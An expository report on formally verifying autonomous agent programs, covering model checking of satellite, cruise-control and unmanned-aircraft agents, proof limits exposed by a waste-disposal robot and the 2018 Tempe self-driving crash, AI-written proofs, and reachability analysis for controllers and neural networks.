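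Agent JPF (AJPF) extends PathFinder so that formulas can refer to the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. The Gwendolen program runs inside an interpreter, which itself runs inside PathFinder. In the earlier aircraft study, checking one rule this way took minutes or hours. But as Luckcuck and colleagues point out, AJPF checks the code that the agent will run in operation. The checking is done beforehand, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

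To check a formula containing "eventually", the model checker looks for loops, because a program might run forever and the checker cannot simply wait for the event. If an execution returns to an earlier state without the event happening in between, the program could repeat that loop indefinitely, and the formula is false.

The number of states is the main limit on this kind of checking. VEC123's Executive polls seven subsystems. If each could return just two answers, one round of polling would have 2⁷ = 128 possible outcomes, two rounds would have 16,384, and three would have about two million. Many of these lead to the same state, which the checker needs to examine only once, but the growth is still steep. Polling limits the growth somewhat because the Executive receives information only when it polls. A formula with many assumptions also takes longer to check, because the checker tracks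 combinations of a program state and a stage in evaluating the formula.

Engineers cut the number of states by abstraction, replacing detailed information with coarser information. A sensor might report an aircraft 541.2 feet away, on a heading of 220.8 degrees, at 161.3 knots. The Executive could store all three numbers, round them, or keep a single belief that the separation is safe. With the single belief, the checker has two cases to check, but no formula can mention a distance in feet.

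### Satellites and cruise control

Dennis and colleagues' satellite programs were a harder test, because their programmers had not written them with verification in mind. A satellite in low Earth orbit is in contact with a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to do a lot by itself. These satellites had to take up positions in formation. Each thruster had two fuel lines, and the agent could switch to the other if one ruptured.

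A separate layer of software turned raw readings, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into beliefs such as "thruster x is broken". The researchers could read the list of possible inputs from that layer's code. The inputs in the table are perceptions or messages, each of which could be present or absent. The researchers ran the checks on a dual-core MacBook.

| Property | Possible inputs | States | Time |
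|---|---|---|---|
| With sound thrusters, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 2 | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, if thruster x can break but switching fuel lines always repairs it | 4 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| With three thrusters that can break, it eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 8 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| A satellite reports that it is in position only if it believes this | 4 | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
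| The lead agent eventually believes that four satellites have formed a line | 4 | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Whenever the lead agent believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line | 4 | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Each of these results except the one about truthful reports also depends on an assumption about the surroundings, such as that the satellite receives a flight plan when it asks for one. The result about repairs covers only thruster x, because including all three thrusters made the formula too large to process in a reasonable time. The researchers also treated the agent's reasoning as instantaneous. In the model, new information arrives only when the agent acts, so the check doesn't cover a thruster that breaks while the agent is choosing a plan. "Every combination of perceptions" therefore includes only perceptions the researchers chose to list, arriving only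 when the agent acts.

Even so, the checker found gaps in programs that had already been through simulation and trials on physical test satellites. The agent had no suitable plan if it received a report of a broken thruster after abandoning a manoeuvre, or if a thruster broke again after a repair. The programmers added plans for both cases. Dennis and colleagues would also like to include probabilities, since manoeuvres are not guaranteed to succeed. The checker might then calculate, for example, how often the agent avoids a bad state if its sensor data are correct 98% of the time.

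For the cruise control, other researchers had already proved that cars obeying certain rules about distance would not collide. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that was meant to follow these rules while also trying to reach the speed limit. A second version followed the British rules on lanes, keeping left and overtaking on the right. The check was whether the extra goals ever made the agent break the distance rules. For acceleration, the formula was:

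□(A accelerate ⇒ B safe)

Here A means that the agent has just taken the action. The car accelerates only if its agent believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. The equivalent property was also proved for changing lanes. The single-lane agent has four possible inputs, giving 16 combinations, and the lane-changing agent has seven, giving 128. Four of the 16 have the driver braking and accelerating at once, which is worth checking because a faulty sensor could report it.

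### Twenty-three properties for an unmanned aircraft

In their earlier study, Webster and colleagues chose rules that could conflict. An aircraft meeting another head-on must turn right, but near an aerodrome it must make its turns to the left unless told otherwise. Their agent gave avoidance priority over navigation. To test AJPF, they removed that priority, so that the agent would start turning right to avoid an object and then turn left to follow its route. AJPF found the fault when they checked the head-on rule.

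The later study of VEC123 has 23 properties, including seven from the rules of the air and fourteen from interviews with experts about airmanship. For each property, the researchers explain why the formula adequately expresses the requirement, and the explanation usually depends on other parts of the aircraft.

| No. | Requirement for a pilot | What the formula requires of the Executive | Main assumptions |
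|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Turn right when meeting head-on; avoid collisions even with clearance; do not fly dangerously close | If it believes there is an intruder, it eventually enters the emergency-avoid phase | The sensor reports every intruder, and the planner's route avoids it |
| 4 | Do not taxi without permission | It believes it is taxiing, lining up or taking off only if it believes it has clearance | The planner uses only cleared routes, and the flight controls follow them |
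| 5–6 | Keep 500 feet from people and objects, and 1,000 feet above obstacles in towns | After a sensor alert in flight, it eventually enters the emergency-avoid phase | Sensor, planner and flight controls work properly |
| 7 | Do not leave for certain airfields without radio contact in poor weather | It stays at the ramp | Weather reports are correct, and the aircraft moves only on command |
| 8–14 | Pay attention to air traffic control, other aircraft, surroundings, fuel, position, route and the aircraft's condition | It polls each subsystem again and again | Each subsystem passes on any news when polled |
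| 15–16 | Pursue the mission until it is complete, then stop | It keeps the goal until it believes the mission is complete, then drops it | There is one mission per run |
| 17–19 | Check the fuel before taxiing, cruising and approach | It has a belief about the fuel level when it orders each route | The reading is up to date |
| 20–21 | Re-route around closed airspace | After a notice of closure, it eventually orders a diversion | Notices are genuine, and diversions are valid |

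Properties 1 to 3 have the same formula because the Executive can respond to an intruder only by entering the emergency-avoid phase. One of the rules calls for "all possible measures" to avoid a collision, which for the Executive means that single step. The sensor and the planner handle whatever distinguishes the three rules, such as the direction of the turn. The earlier agent set its own direction, so its formula was stronger: □(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right)). This formula specifies a right turn and allows no delay.

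Some of the other formulas also differ from the requirements beside them. The polling properties use □◇, which means that something keeps happening for ever. The requirement for property 8 is to pay attention to air traffic control's instructions, but an Executive that regularly polled air traffic control and ignored every instruction would satisfy the formula. Property 7 is too strict, because once the weather has been bad, the formula requires the aircraft to stay at the ramp for ever, even if the weather clears.

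Property 9 deals with watching for other aircraft "during flight". The Executive polls the detect-and-avoid sensor while cruising or avoiding an intruder, but not during take-off or approach, and the researchers wrote the formula to match. The formula for the 500-foot rule covers the approach, but the Executive receives no new alerts from the sensor at that stage, so the rule has little to apply to. A certifying body would presumably want to know why the aircraft stops checking for traffic as it comes in to land, but the checker's output would give it no reason to ask.

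Property 16 requires the Executive to stop pursuing a mission once it is complete, another requirement that nobody would need to give a human pilot.

### Checking a distance of 500 feet

In the main checks, the model represents the surroundings as messages, such as a sensor alert, without positions or distances. To check the 500-foot separation, Webster and colleagues built a more detailed model with headings, speeds, latitudes and longitudes. They reduced the Executive to the plans it needs to avoid traffic. In this model, a single intruder approaches head-on at the same altitude and never changes course. VEC123 turns right when the sensor detects the intruder, and turns back towards its route once the intruder is out of range.

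Property 22 is □¬B separationUnsafe, meaning that the agent never believes the separation is unsafe. The model adds the belief "separationUnsafe" exactly when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, so in this model the belief always matches the actual separation. The property held when the sensor had a range of 20,000 feet. The researchers then checked every range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (about 16,700 to 20,000 feet) in one-metre steps, and the property held in all 1,001 cases.

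In a detailed flight simulation of the encounter at the 20,000-foot range, the closest distance was 820 feet, compared with 1,129 feet in the model. One cause was that the model's aircraft changed heading instantly, while the aircraft in the simulation turned at 0.83 degrees per second. At that rate, the initial turn of 10.6 degrees takes nearly 13 seconds. With the turn rate added, the model gave 929 feet, and the property still held at every range. The remaining 109-foot difference may be due to the time the aircraft takes to roll into the turn.

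The model is still optimistic, though 820 feet is well above 500. The check also covers only one intruder on one course, with 1,001 values for the sensor's range. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that a single run looks much like a test, but answer that the checker examines the property at every step and reports how any violation arose. Those features are useful, but the result is closer to a very thorough set of tests than to a proof about head-on encounters in general.

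They conclude more generally that a more realistic model can leave more of the program unchecked. A model with a single yes-or-no alert covers everything the sensor can send to the Executive. In a model with positions and speeds, the aircraft might never meet head-on, so the checker would never reach the code for such encounters. They recommend using several models with different amounts of detail and varying the intruder's speed, heading and starting point, although this makes runs longer.

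### A leftover fuel reading

Property 23 led the researchers to a real error. It requires the Executive to delete every belief about its fuel level eventually:

□(B fuel(level, L, N) ⇒ ◇¬B fuel(level, L, N))

L is the amount of fuel and N is the number of the message that reported it. If an old reading stayed in the database, the Executive could hold two beliefs about the fuel level at once and approve a route that needed more fuel than was left.

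AJPF reported a violation after 5 minutes 41 seconds and 28 states. The researchers ran it again in a slower mode that prints the agent's beliefs at each step, and found a fuel reading of 200 litres still in the database after the aircraft had landed at Sumburgh, in Shetland, and parked. The Executive received a fuel reading at three points in the flight but deleted it at only two. The missing deletion was at the start, when the Executive was planning its route to the runway, and not in the plans for approach and landing, which the researchers had suspected. They fixed the error by adding one instruction.

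The check then succeeded after exploring 365 states in 1 hour 58 minutes 46 seconds, or roughly 20 seconds per state. It took much longer than finding the error because the checker can stop at the first violation but must explore the whole state space to confirm a property.

Flight simulation had missed the error because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel. Something similar happened with the satellites. These two cases are probably the best argument for model checking so far, although the researchers who reported them had also applied the method themselves.

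The corrected program might still hold two fuel levels for a while. The formula only requires each reading to disappear eventually, so an Executive that deleted the old reading a minute after receiving a new one would satisfy it. Ruling this out would require another formula stating that the Executive never has two different fuel levels among its beliefs at the same time.

Webster and colleagues add that AJPF itself would have to pass a rigorous assessment, called tool qualification, before an aviation authority could accept its results as evidence.

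### Cheaper proofs

Dennis and colleagues called the slowness of agent verification their most urgent problem. Since then, another kind of software proof has come to take far less work. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It can confirm statements about far more cases than a model checker could enumerate, because it doesn't have to visit states one by one. But someone has to write the proof, which used to take experts years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

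AI systems can now write such proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 small test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on specified inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 100 million digits, so no checker could try them one at a time. The proofs assume a particular model of the processor and of the Linux operating system.

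Other results support the same conclusion. Theorem used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof assistant's language to another's, and to verify the translation. It estimates that this took about two person-days of human work instead of 2.75 person-years. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the whole run of a compiled Linux program on the x86 processors common in ordinary computers. A proof about compiled code doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. Such a proof would be valuable for an agent like the Executive, since AJPF checks it on a special virtual machine, not the one it would use in flight.

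Nobody has to read these proofs in full. Anthropic's run to 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that mistakes by the AI do little harm here because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately.

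None of these proofs is about a belief-desire-intention agent, but researchers have begun to consider proof assistants for agents, for example in *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025). If the approach works, it could ease the limit that restricted Dennis and colleagues to one repairable thruster.

It would help less with choosing the formulas. "The program does not crash" is a sensible requirement for almost any library, so Anthropic and Theorem could apply much the same property to all 123, but an aircraft's agent needs requirements of its own. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had an AI model formalise a toolkit for building AI agents, and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts.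 They accept that the bugs were real, but say that such a run doesn't yet settle whether the code is correct. For VEC123, an AI system might well prove all 23 properties in an afternoon, including one that wrongly keeps the aircraft on the ground after the weather has cleared.

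## Why a verified agent does not establish a safe system

Webster and colleagues checked 23 properties of the beliefs and actions of the agent program in VEC123, the simulated unmanned aircraft. A certifying body wants to know whether the aircraft will hit anything. Using the checked properties to answer that requires further premises about the sensor, the planner, the flight controls and the other aircraft, and checking the agent program alone cannot establish any of them.

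### From what the agent believes to what is true

Dennis and colleagues check □B ¬bad ("the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening") in place of □¬bad ("nothing bad ever happens"). Deriving the second from the first requires a premise:

- Checked: □B ¬bad
- Premise: □(B ¬bad ⇒ ¬bad), which means that whenever the agent believes that nothing bad is happening, it is right
- Conclusion: □¬bad

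The step is trivial, so the conclusion depends on the premise, which concerns the sensors and the software that turns their readings into beliefs. The premise fails only when the agent wrongly believes there is no danger. It still holds when the agent believes in a danger that doesn't exist, although a needless turn can itself create a hazard.

An accident at Warsaw in 1993, similar to the later one in Moscow, shows how such a premise can fail. An Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway. Its software blocked reverse thrust unless it received pulses from the turning wheels, which the designers had taken to mean that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned, so the wheels didn't turn, reverse thrust stayed off and the aircraft overran the runway. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, Jackson (2009) uses this account, which he says is simplified, to argue that engineers should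 state critical properties in physical terms, such as "on the ground" rather than "receiving wheel pulses". Somebody might then have asked whether the two always go together.

### The premises for avoiding another aircraft

For VEC123, the argument from an approaching aircraft to an avoiding manoeuvre has four links. AJPF, the model checker, establishes one of them.

| Link | Formula | Status |
|---|---|---|
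| Detection | □(intruder ⇒ ◇B intruder) | Assumed |
| Decision | □(B intruder ⇒ ◇B avoiding) | Checked |
| Planning | □(B avoiding ⇒ ◇path) | Assumed |
| Flight | □(path ⇒ ◇flown) | Assumed |

Here "intruder" means that another aircraft really is on a collision course, and "B avoiding" means that the agent program, the Executive, believes it has entered the emergency-avoid phase. The term "path" means that the planner has issued a path around the intruder, and "flown" means that VEC123 has followed it. Together the four formulas imply □(intruder ⇒ ◇flown), meaning that whenever there is an intruder, VEC123 eventually flies around it.

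That still doesn't rule out a collision, because none of the formulas sets a deadline. In the earlier example, the aircraft would meet 30 seconds after the sensor detects the intruder. The main model of VEC123's surroundings contains no positions and therefore no collisions, so an Executive that took 40 seconds to react would pass the check. Engineers therefore have to put a time limit on every ◇ and show that the limits add up to less than 30 seconds. AJPF's property language has no symbol for a time limit, so they have to establish the Executive's reaction time some other way.

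The path must also keep enough separation from the intruder, and whether it does depends on what the intruder does next. Webster and colleagues checked for a separation of 500 feet from an intruder that flew straight on. A path that stays well clear of such an aircraft may lead to a collision with one that turns.

Finally, the aircraft has to be running the program that AJPF checked, and its computer has to execute that program correctly. Jackson cites an electronic voting system that was certified for an election in 2003, but somebody then installed a different version in the voting booths, so the certificate did not cover the software in use.

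### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with illustrative figures shows how much a perfect agent can contribute. Suppose VEC123 meets an intruder on a collision course once every 1,000 flight hours. If VEC123 does nothing, one in ten of these encounters ends in a collision; in the rest, the other pilot prevents it or the aircraft miss by chance. Over a million flight hours, VEC123 would have 1,000 encounters, and 100 of them would end in a collision if it never reacted.

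Let m be the fraction of intruders that the sensor misses, and e the fraction of detected intruders that the agent mishandles. If everything else works, the expected number of collisions per million flight hours is:

100 × (m + (1 − m) × e)

| Agent mishandles | Sensor misses 1 in 100 | Sensor misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.99 | 1.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.10 |

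With the poorer sensor, removing all the agent's remaining errors reduces collisions only from 1.10 to 1.00 per million hours. With the better sensor, the same improvement halves the risk, so a proof about the agent is worth more when the rest of the aircraft is good.

The calculation also assumes that the sensor's misses are unrelated to the other pilot's chances of seeing VEC123. That assumption could easily be false. Fog could impair both the sensor and the pilot's view, in which case more than one missed encounter in ten would end in a collision.

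### A robot that was proved correct

Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, wrote a program for a simulated waste-disposal robot, proved it correct and then ran it. The robot moves around a grid in which some squares contain rubbish and some have bins. It keeps a view of the grid, which gives each square either an amount of rubbish or the label "unknown". In outline, the program works like this:

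- If the amount on the robot's own square is unknown, it senses the amount.
- If it is carrying nothing and its square has rubbish, it picks up as much as it can carry.
- If it is carrying rubbish, it moves to a bin and drops the load there.
- If it is carrying nothing and its square is clean, it moves to a square with rubbish, or to an unknown square if it knows of no rubbish.
- If it is carrying nothing and its view shows every square clean, it stops.

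The proof uses a score that measures the remaining work. Each unit of rubbish in the robot's view counts as 1, each unit it is carrying counts as ½, and each unknown square counts as one more than the most rubbish a square can hold. If that maximum is 3, an unknown square adds 4 to the score. If the robot then senses 3 units there, the square's contribution falls to 3. Picking them up reduces it to 1½, and dropping them in a bin reduces it to 0. Moving doesn't change the score, but the robot never moves twice in a row. The score therefore keeps falling until it reaches zero, which happens exactly when the robot has achieved its goal.

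The proof relies on the unstated assumptions that there is at least one bin and that the robot's view is correct wherever it gives an amount of litter. The view could be wrong if there was a sensing error, another robot has cleaned the square or somebody has dropped more litter. Winikoff started the robot with false views and observed several kinds of failure. The examples below assume that the robot can carry everything on the square.

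| Robot's view of a square | Actual contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Rubbish | The robot never goes there, and finishes in the belief that it has cleaned the whole grid |
| Rubbish | Nothing | It tries to pick up the missing rubbish again and again, without end |
| 1 unit | 3 units | It picks up all 3, its view falls to −2, and it later aborts because no plan fits |
| 1 unit | 2 units | Its view falls to −1, which happens to be the code for "unknown", so it senses the square again and recovers |

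Without a bin, the robot fails as soon as it has rubbish to deliver. Winikoff lists further unstated assumptions, including that nothing blocks the robot's path, that it navigates perfectly and that it never breaks down.

The endless loop exposes a gap in Winikoff's proof. Picking up rubbish lowers the score only if there is rubbish to pick up, but the program uses only the robot's view. The proof was informal and written in prose. A proof assistant would have rejected that step until somebody supplied the missing assumption, so this criticism applies less to computer-checked proofs.

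The false completion is more serious. The robot's formal goal is that its *view* shows every square clean. It does, so the program has met its specification even though rubbish remains on the floor. Even a flawless proof of the same specification would not have revealed this. Winikoff says that engineers who thought about the robot's wider purpose would instead have set the goal that the grid itself is free of rubbish.

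Testing found these failures quickly. A run of 100 tests with random starting conditions produced the false completion and the endless loop. A run of 1,000 tests took less than half a second and produced all four results in the table.

### Why "eventually" requires too much and too little

Winikoff also criticises the usual specification of an agent's success, ◇goal ("eventually the agent achieves its goal"), as too strong, because success may be impossible. A blocked path can cut off part of the grid, or the robot may be unable to hold enough fuel to reach its destination. No program could satisfy the formula in those conditions, so nobody could prove it.

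He suggests requiring success only where it is possible:

(I ∧ ∃A [A]G) ⇒ [P]G

I stands for the assumptions about the starting state, G for the goal, A for a sequence of actions and P for the agent's program. [A]G means that G must hold after the agent carries out A, and ∃ means "there exists". The formula means that if some sequence of actions would achieve the goal, the program must achieve it.

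Winikoff points out that even this formula isn't quite right. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors and the agent may open only one. Opening one of the doors wins the prize, so the formula requires the agent to win, but the agent can't know which door to choose. He thinks a definition that accounts for the agent's information would solve this.

For an aircraft, such a definition would create a new difficulty. If an intruder comes out of cloud 200 metres ahead, an earlier turn would have avoided it, but VEC123 had no reason to make one. A fair specification would excuse that failure, but it would also excuse more failures in an aircraft with a short-range sensor, because that aircraft has less information. A regulator would probably do better to define a fixed set of encounters that every aircraft must be able to avoid.

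The requirement ◇goal (the goal is eventually achieved) is also too weak, because a success that comes too late may be useless. How soon is reasonable depends on the job, since a dirtier grid takes longer to clean. Winikoff therefore compares the program with the best possible solution and requires its cost to stay within some multiple of that solution's cost.

Across 57,344 starting states on a two-by-two grid, the robot travelled 6.18 squares on average. The worst case was 26 squares, but it occurred in only four of those states, so random tests would probably miss it. A proof that the robot eventually finishes wouldn't distinguish a journey of 6 squares from one of 26.

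### Connecting tests and proofs

As a remedy, Winikoff proposes that developers first analyse what could go wrong, including human errors, and match the amount of evidence to the risk. They should also state what the software relies on. For the robot, this would have led them to ask why anyone should expect its view to be correct.

The second part connects testing to proof through a series of comparisons, each of which changes one thing:

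1. Run the program on selected tests, then on every starting state within small limits. If the second run finds new errors, the tests were inadequate.
2. Run an abstract model on every state within small limits, and compare its errors with the program's. A difference suggests that the model doesn't match the program.
3. Compare the model's results within those limits with a proof that covers all cases. If they disagree, either the limits are too narrow or the proof has a gap.

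Winikoff ran the robot's program from 35,840,000 starting states on the two-by-two grid, which took just under 44 minutes. These runs found the same kinds of error as the 1,000 random tests. The abstract model also agreed with the program, except that it rejected negative amounts of rubbish. Once he required a bin and started the robot with every square unknown, the model produced no errors. This gave him more confidence in the proof, under assumptions he could now state.

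He calls the proposal tentative, and the robot is a very small example. The comparisons are good at uncovering assumptions, but they don't provide evidence that the assumptions hold. For example, they show that the robot must perceive rubbish correctly, but someone still has to measure how often it does.

### How many deaths software errors cause

Winikoff argues more broadly that proofs about programs address only a small share of what goes wrong. He cites a study by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie of roughly 1,100 accidental deaths up to 1992 in which computers played a causal part. MacKenzie attributed more than 90% of them to faulty interaction between people and computers, often caused by poor interfaces or organisational failings. Physical faults such as electromagnetic interference accounted for another 4%, and software errors for no more than 3%, or 30 deaths. Winikoff concludes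 that checking code against its specification would not have prevented the other 97%.

Jackson uses the same 3% to argue that code is rarely the weakest link. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) also cites it and adds that errors in requirements are by far the largest class of mistakes by software developers. MacKenzie's breakdown, as Winikoff quotes it, has no separate category for requirements, so it doesn't by itself support that claim.

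The 3% figure depends heavily on one event. Of the 30 deaths, 28 occurred in the 1991 Gulf War, when faulty software caused a Patriot battery to miss an incoming missile. Without those deaths, the share would be about 0.2%. The other two deaths involved a radiotherapy machine, presumably the Therac-25, to which the National Research Council attributes more than five deaths. The Council also found very little reliable data on software failures in general. A software failure leaves no broken part, such as a fractured spar, for investigators to examine, and often only the manufacturer has the expertise to work out what happened.

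Jackson allows that a low share of deaths from software errors might also mean that developers of dangerous systems already check their code carefully. He still regards correct code as vital, and notes that coding errors cause a much larger share of security failures.

The figures are also old, from a time when people operated nearly all of these machines. When a program replaces the operator, some mistakes that MacKenzie would have counted as human become mistakes in the program or its requirements. No comparable count seems to exist for autonomous systems. Tuovinen's *Death by AI* reports well over 30 fatal accidents involving autonomous vehicles, most of them Teslas, from a search of three public databases. In many cases it was unclear whether the automation was switched on, so these accidents can't provide new percentages.

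Formal methods can deal with some human errors. Winikoff describes work by John Rushby and others that modelled both a cockpit system and a pilot's understanding of it, then used a model checker to look for situations in which the pilot would be wrong about the system's mode. Such work addresses part of MacKenzie's largest category, but it requires a model of the pilot, which a check of the agent program alone doesn't include.

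### The death in Tempe

One well-documented accident shows how several kinds of cause combine. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Fortune (2019) reported on the documents the investigators released, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* covers the state's role.

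| Kind of cause | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Perception | The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path |
| Design | Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The system would not brake hard just to soften a collision, and Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking |
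| Human | The operator was looking down, towards her phone, until about a second before impact. Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk, and may have been impaired by drugs |
| Organisation | Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and lacked staff with a background in safety management |
| Regulation | Arizona's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice, and the state collected no safety information from the companies |

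Suppose Uber had also had a proof that its program responds to pedestrians, written in the same form as the rule for VEC123:

□(B pedestrianAhead ⇒ ◇B braking)

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so the left-hand side of this formula was never true of her. The formula would therefore have held throughout the accident, as it would for a car that cannot recognise pedestrians at all.

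The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and it can stop in roughly 30 metres if it brakes hard on a dry road. "The intruder is detected in time" is therefore two premises, that the system notices something is there and that it identifies the object well enough to choose the right response.

The causes in the table also depended on one another. The system would not brake in an emergency to soften a collision, so it relied on the operator to step in. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road. It also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had not taken effective measures against this, so the safeguard depended on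 the operator's attention, which Uber should have expected to lapse.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's and Arizona's failings as contributing factors. A count like MacKenzie's that assigned one cause to each death would probably attribute this one to human interaction with a computer. But better perception or a different braking design might also have prevented it, so counts of single causes can understate how much the software contributed. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving, and the NTSB judged that this reduced the risk.

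### The verifiers' reply

Dennis and colleagues write that their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects", and they don't claim that their proofs make a system safe. They doubt that any model of the surroundings could support a stronger claim, because a coarse model may be far from reality and a detailed one, with probabilities and continuous motion, is often too hard to analyse.

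They would rather check the agent by itself and state everything else as an assumption. In their satellite study, for example, they acknowledge that they did not consider corrupted messages or malicious agents. For the cruise control, they assume that the car correctly calculates whether it is a safe distance from the car in front.

Much depends on that assumption. The calculation uses the positions and speeds of both cars, their reaction time and limits on how hard they brake and accelerate. One of its terms is the braking distance of the car behind, v²/2b, where v is that car's speed and b is the weakest braking expected of it. At 30 metres per second, with b at 6 metres per second squared, this comes to 75 metres. If a wet road halves b and nobody updates the figure, the true braking distance is 150 metres. The agent would still accelerate only when it believed this was safe, as proved,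 but the distance behind that belief could be 75 metres too short.

Because the assumption is stated, an engineer can find it and ask whether it holds on wet roads. The four links for VEC123 follow the same approach, since Dennis and colleagues want to combine results about the agent with separate results about the rest of the system. Their reply therefore answers any charge that they claim too much. Winikoff's complaint about the size of the programs is also weaker now. In 2010 his example of what AJPF's developers could verify was a six-line program with three agents, but they have since checked satellites and an aircraft's Executive.

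Both sides accept that a correct agent can act on false beliefs, but they differ over how much attention the agent's decisions deserve. Dennis and colleagues put those decisions first, and compare the agent to a human operator with the same sensor information. This comparison works well for a satellite, whose operators on the ground also depend on its sensors, but less well for a car, whose driver can see the road directly. In Tempe, an attentive driver would have recognised a woman with a bicycle without the car's software.

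It is also unclear how well stating assumptions protects against those nobody has noticed. Dennis and colleagues' method has an advantage over Winikoff's handwritten proof because the checker also covers misleading perceptions, but people still choose which perceptions to list. Webster and colleagues explained the assumptions behind each of their properties, but their Executive still received no reports of other traffic during take-off or approach.

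Even an explicit assumption needs evidence. The argument for VEC123 assumes that its sensor reports every intruder. No real sensor does that, so a certifying body would have to ask how often this one misses an intruder and in what conditions.

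## Evidence for sensors, learned components and controllers

The argument that VEC123 avoids other aircraft still needs evidence about its sensor, planner and flight controls, and that evidence varies a lot in strength.

| Premise | Main evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The flight controls follow the path | Mathematical analysis of the aircraft's motion | The aircraft stays within calculated limits, if the model of its motion is right |
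| The planner's path is safe | A proof about the planning method, or a separate check of each finished path | The path keeps its distance from wherever the intruder is expected to fly |
| The sensor detects the intruder | Tests on representative data, and records of the sensor's development | A detection rate in stated conditions |

### Calculating where a vehicle can go

A vehicle controlled by a program is a hybrid system. Its mode changes in discrete steps, for example from "cruise" to "brake", while its position and speed change continuously. A test follows one run, while reachability analysis starts from a range of positions and speeds and calculates a region that contains every state the vehicle could reach from there. If the region contains no collision, no run of the model from that range ends in one.

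For example, a car might be 60 metres from a stationary obstacle and travelling at 19 to 21 metres per second. Its brakes respond after half a second and then slow it by 5 to 7 metres per second each second.

| Time since the brake command | Distance travelled | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 9.5–10.5 m | 19–21 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 25.0–29.0 m | 12–16 m/s |
| 2.5 s | 33.5–42.5 m | 5–11 m/s |
| 4.7 s | 35.3–54.6 m | 0 |

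The car always stops at least 5.4 metres short. If a wet road reduces braking to 3 metres per second squared, the longest stopping distance grows to 84 metres and a collision becomes possible. The car would then have to approach at no more than about 17.5 metres per second.

Few real vehicles have equations this simple, so tools compute a slightly larger set that contains all the reachable states. The model is safe if this set stays clear of the obstacle, but an overlap may be a false alarm. For VEC123, such an analysis could cover a band of intruder speeds, headings and turn rates at once, whereas Webster and colleagues checked 1,001 sensor ranges one by one against a single course.

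A symbolic proof can go further and cover every speed and distance. Let v be the car's speed, d its distance from the obstacle and b the weakest braking expected of it. The proof needs a condition that stays true once it is true, and this one works:

v² ≤ 2bd

While the car brakes at b, both sides shrink at the same rate, 2bv, so the inequality still holds. Harder braking makes the left side shrink faster. At the obstacle d is zero, so v must also be zero, meaning the car has stopped.

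The discrete decisions add another condition. If the controller decides every T seconds and can accelerate at up to a, it may do so only if the inequality will still hold at its next decision:

(v + aT)² ≤ 2b(d − vT − ½aT²)

At 20 metres per second, with a = 2, b = 5 and T = 0.5, the car may accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 54.35 metres away. If it braked immediately, it would stop in 40 metres. Dennis and colleagues' cruise control had to obey rules of this kind.

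Both methods give very strong evidence about the equations, but engineers still have to measure b on real roads.

### Proofs about neural networks

Reachability analysis also works on a neural network, which is a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple switches. The usual property is local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input don't change the output. For an image x, a tolerance ε and every altered image x′:

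(every value in x′ is within ε of its value in x) ⇒ label(x′) = label(x)

A typical ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale.

A toy network shows how the tools work. Its input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron computes max(0, 2x − 1), another computes max(0, 1 − 2x), and the score is 0.3 minus both values. A positive score means "pedestrian". Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 0.2, so bounding them separately only shows that the score is at least −0.1, which doesn't prove that it is always positive. If the tool splits the range at x = 0.5, one of the neurons is always zero in each half, so the score is at least 0.1 and the proof succeeds. In a large network the number of such splits can double with every neuron, so the tools are designed to find good bounds with few splits.

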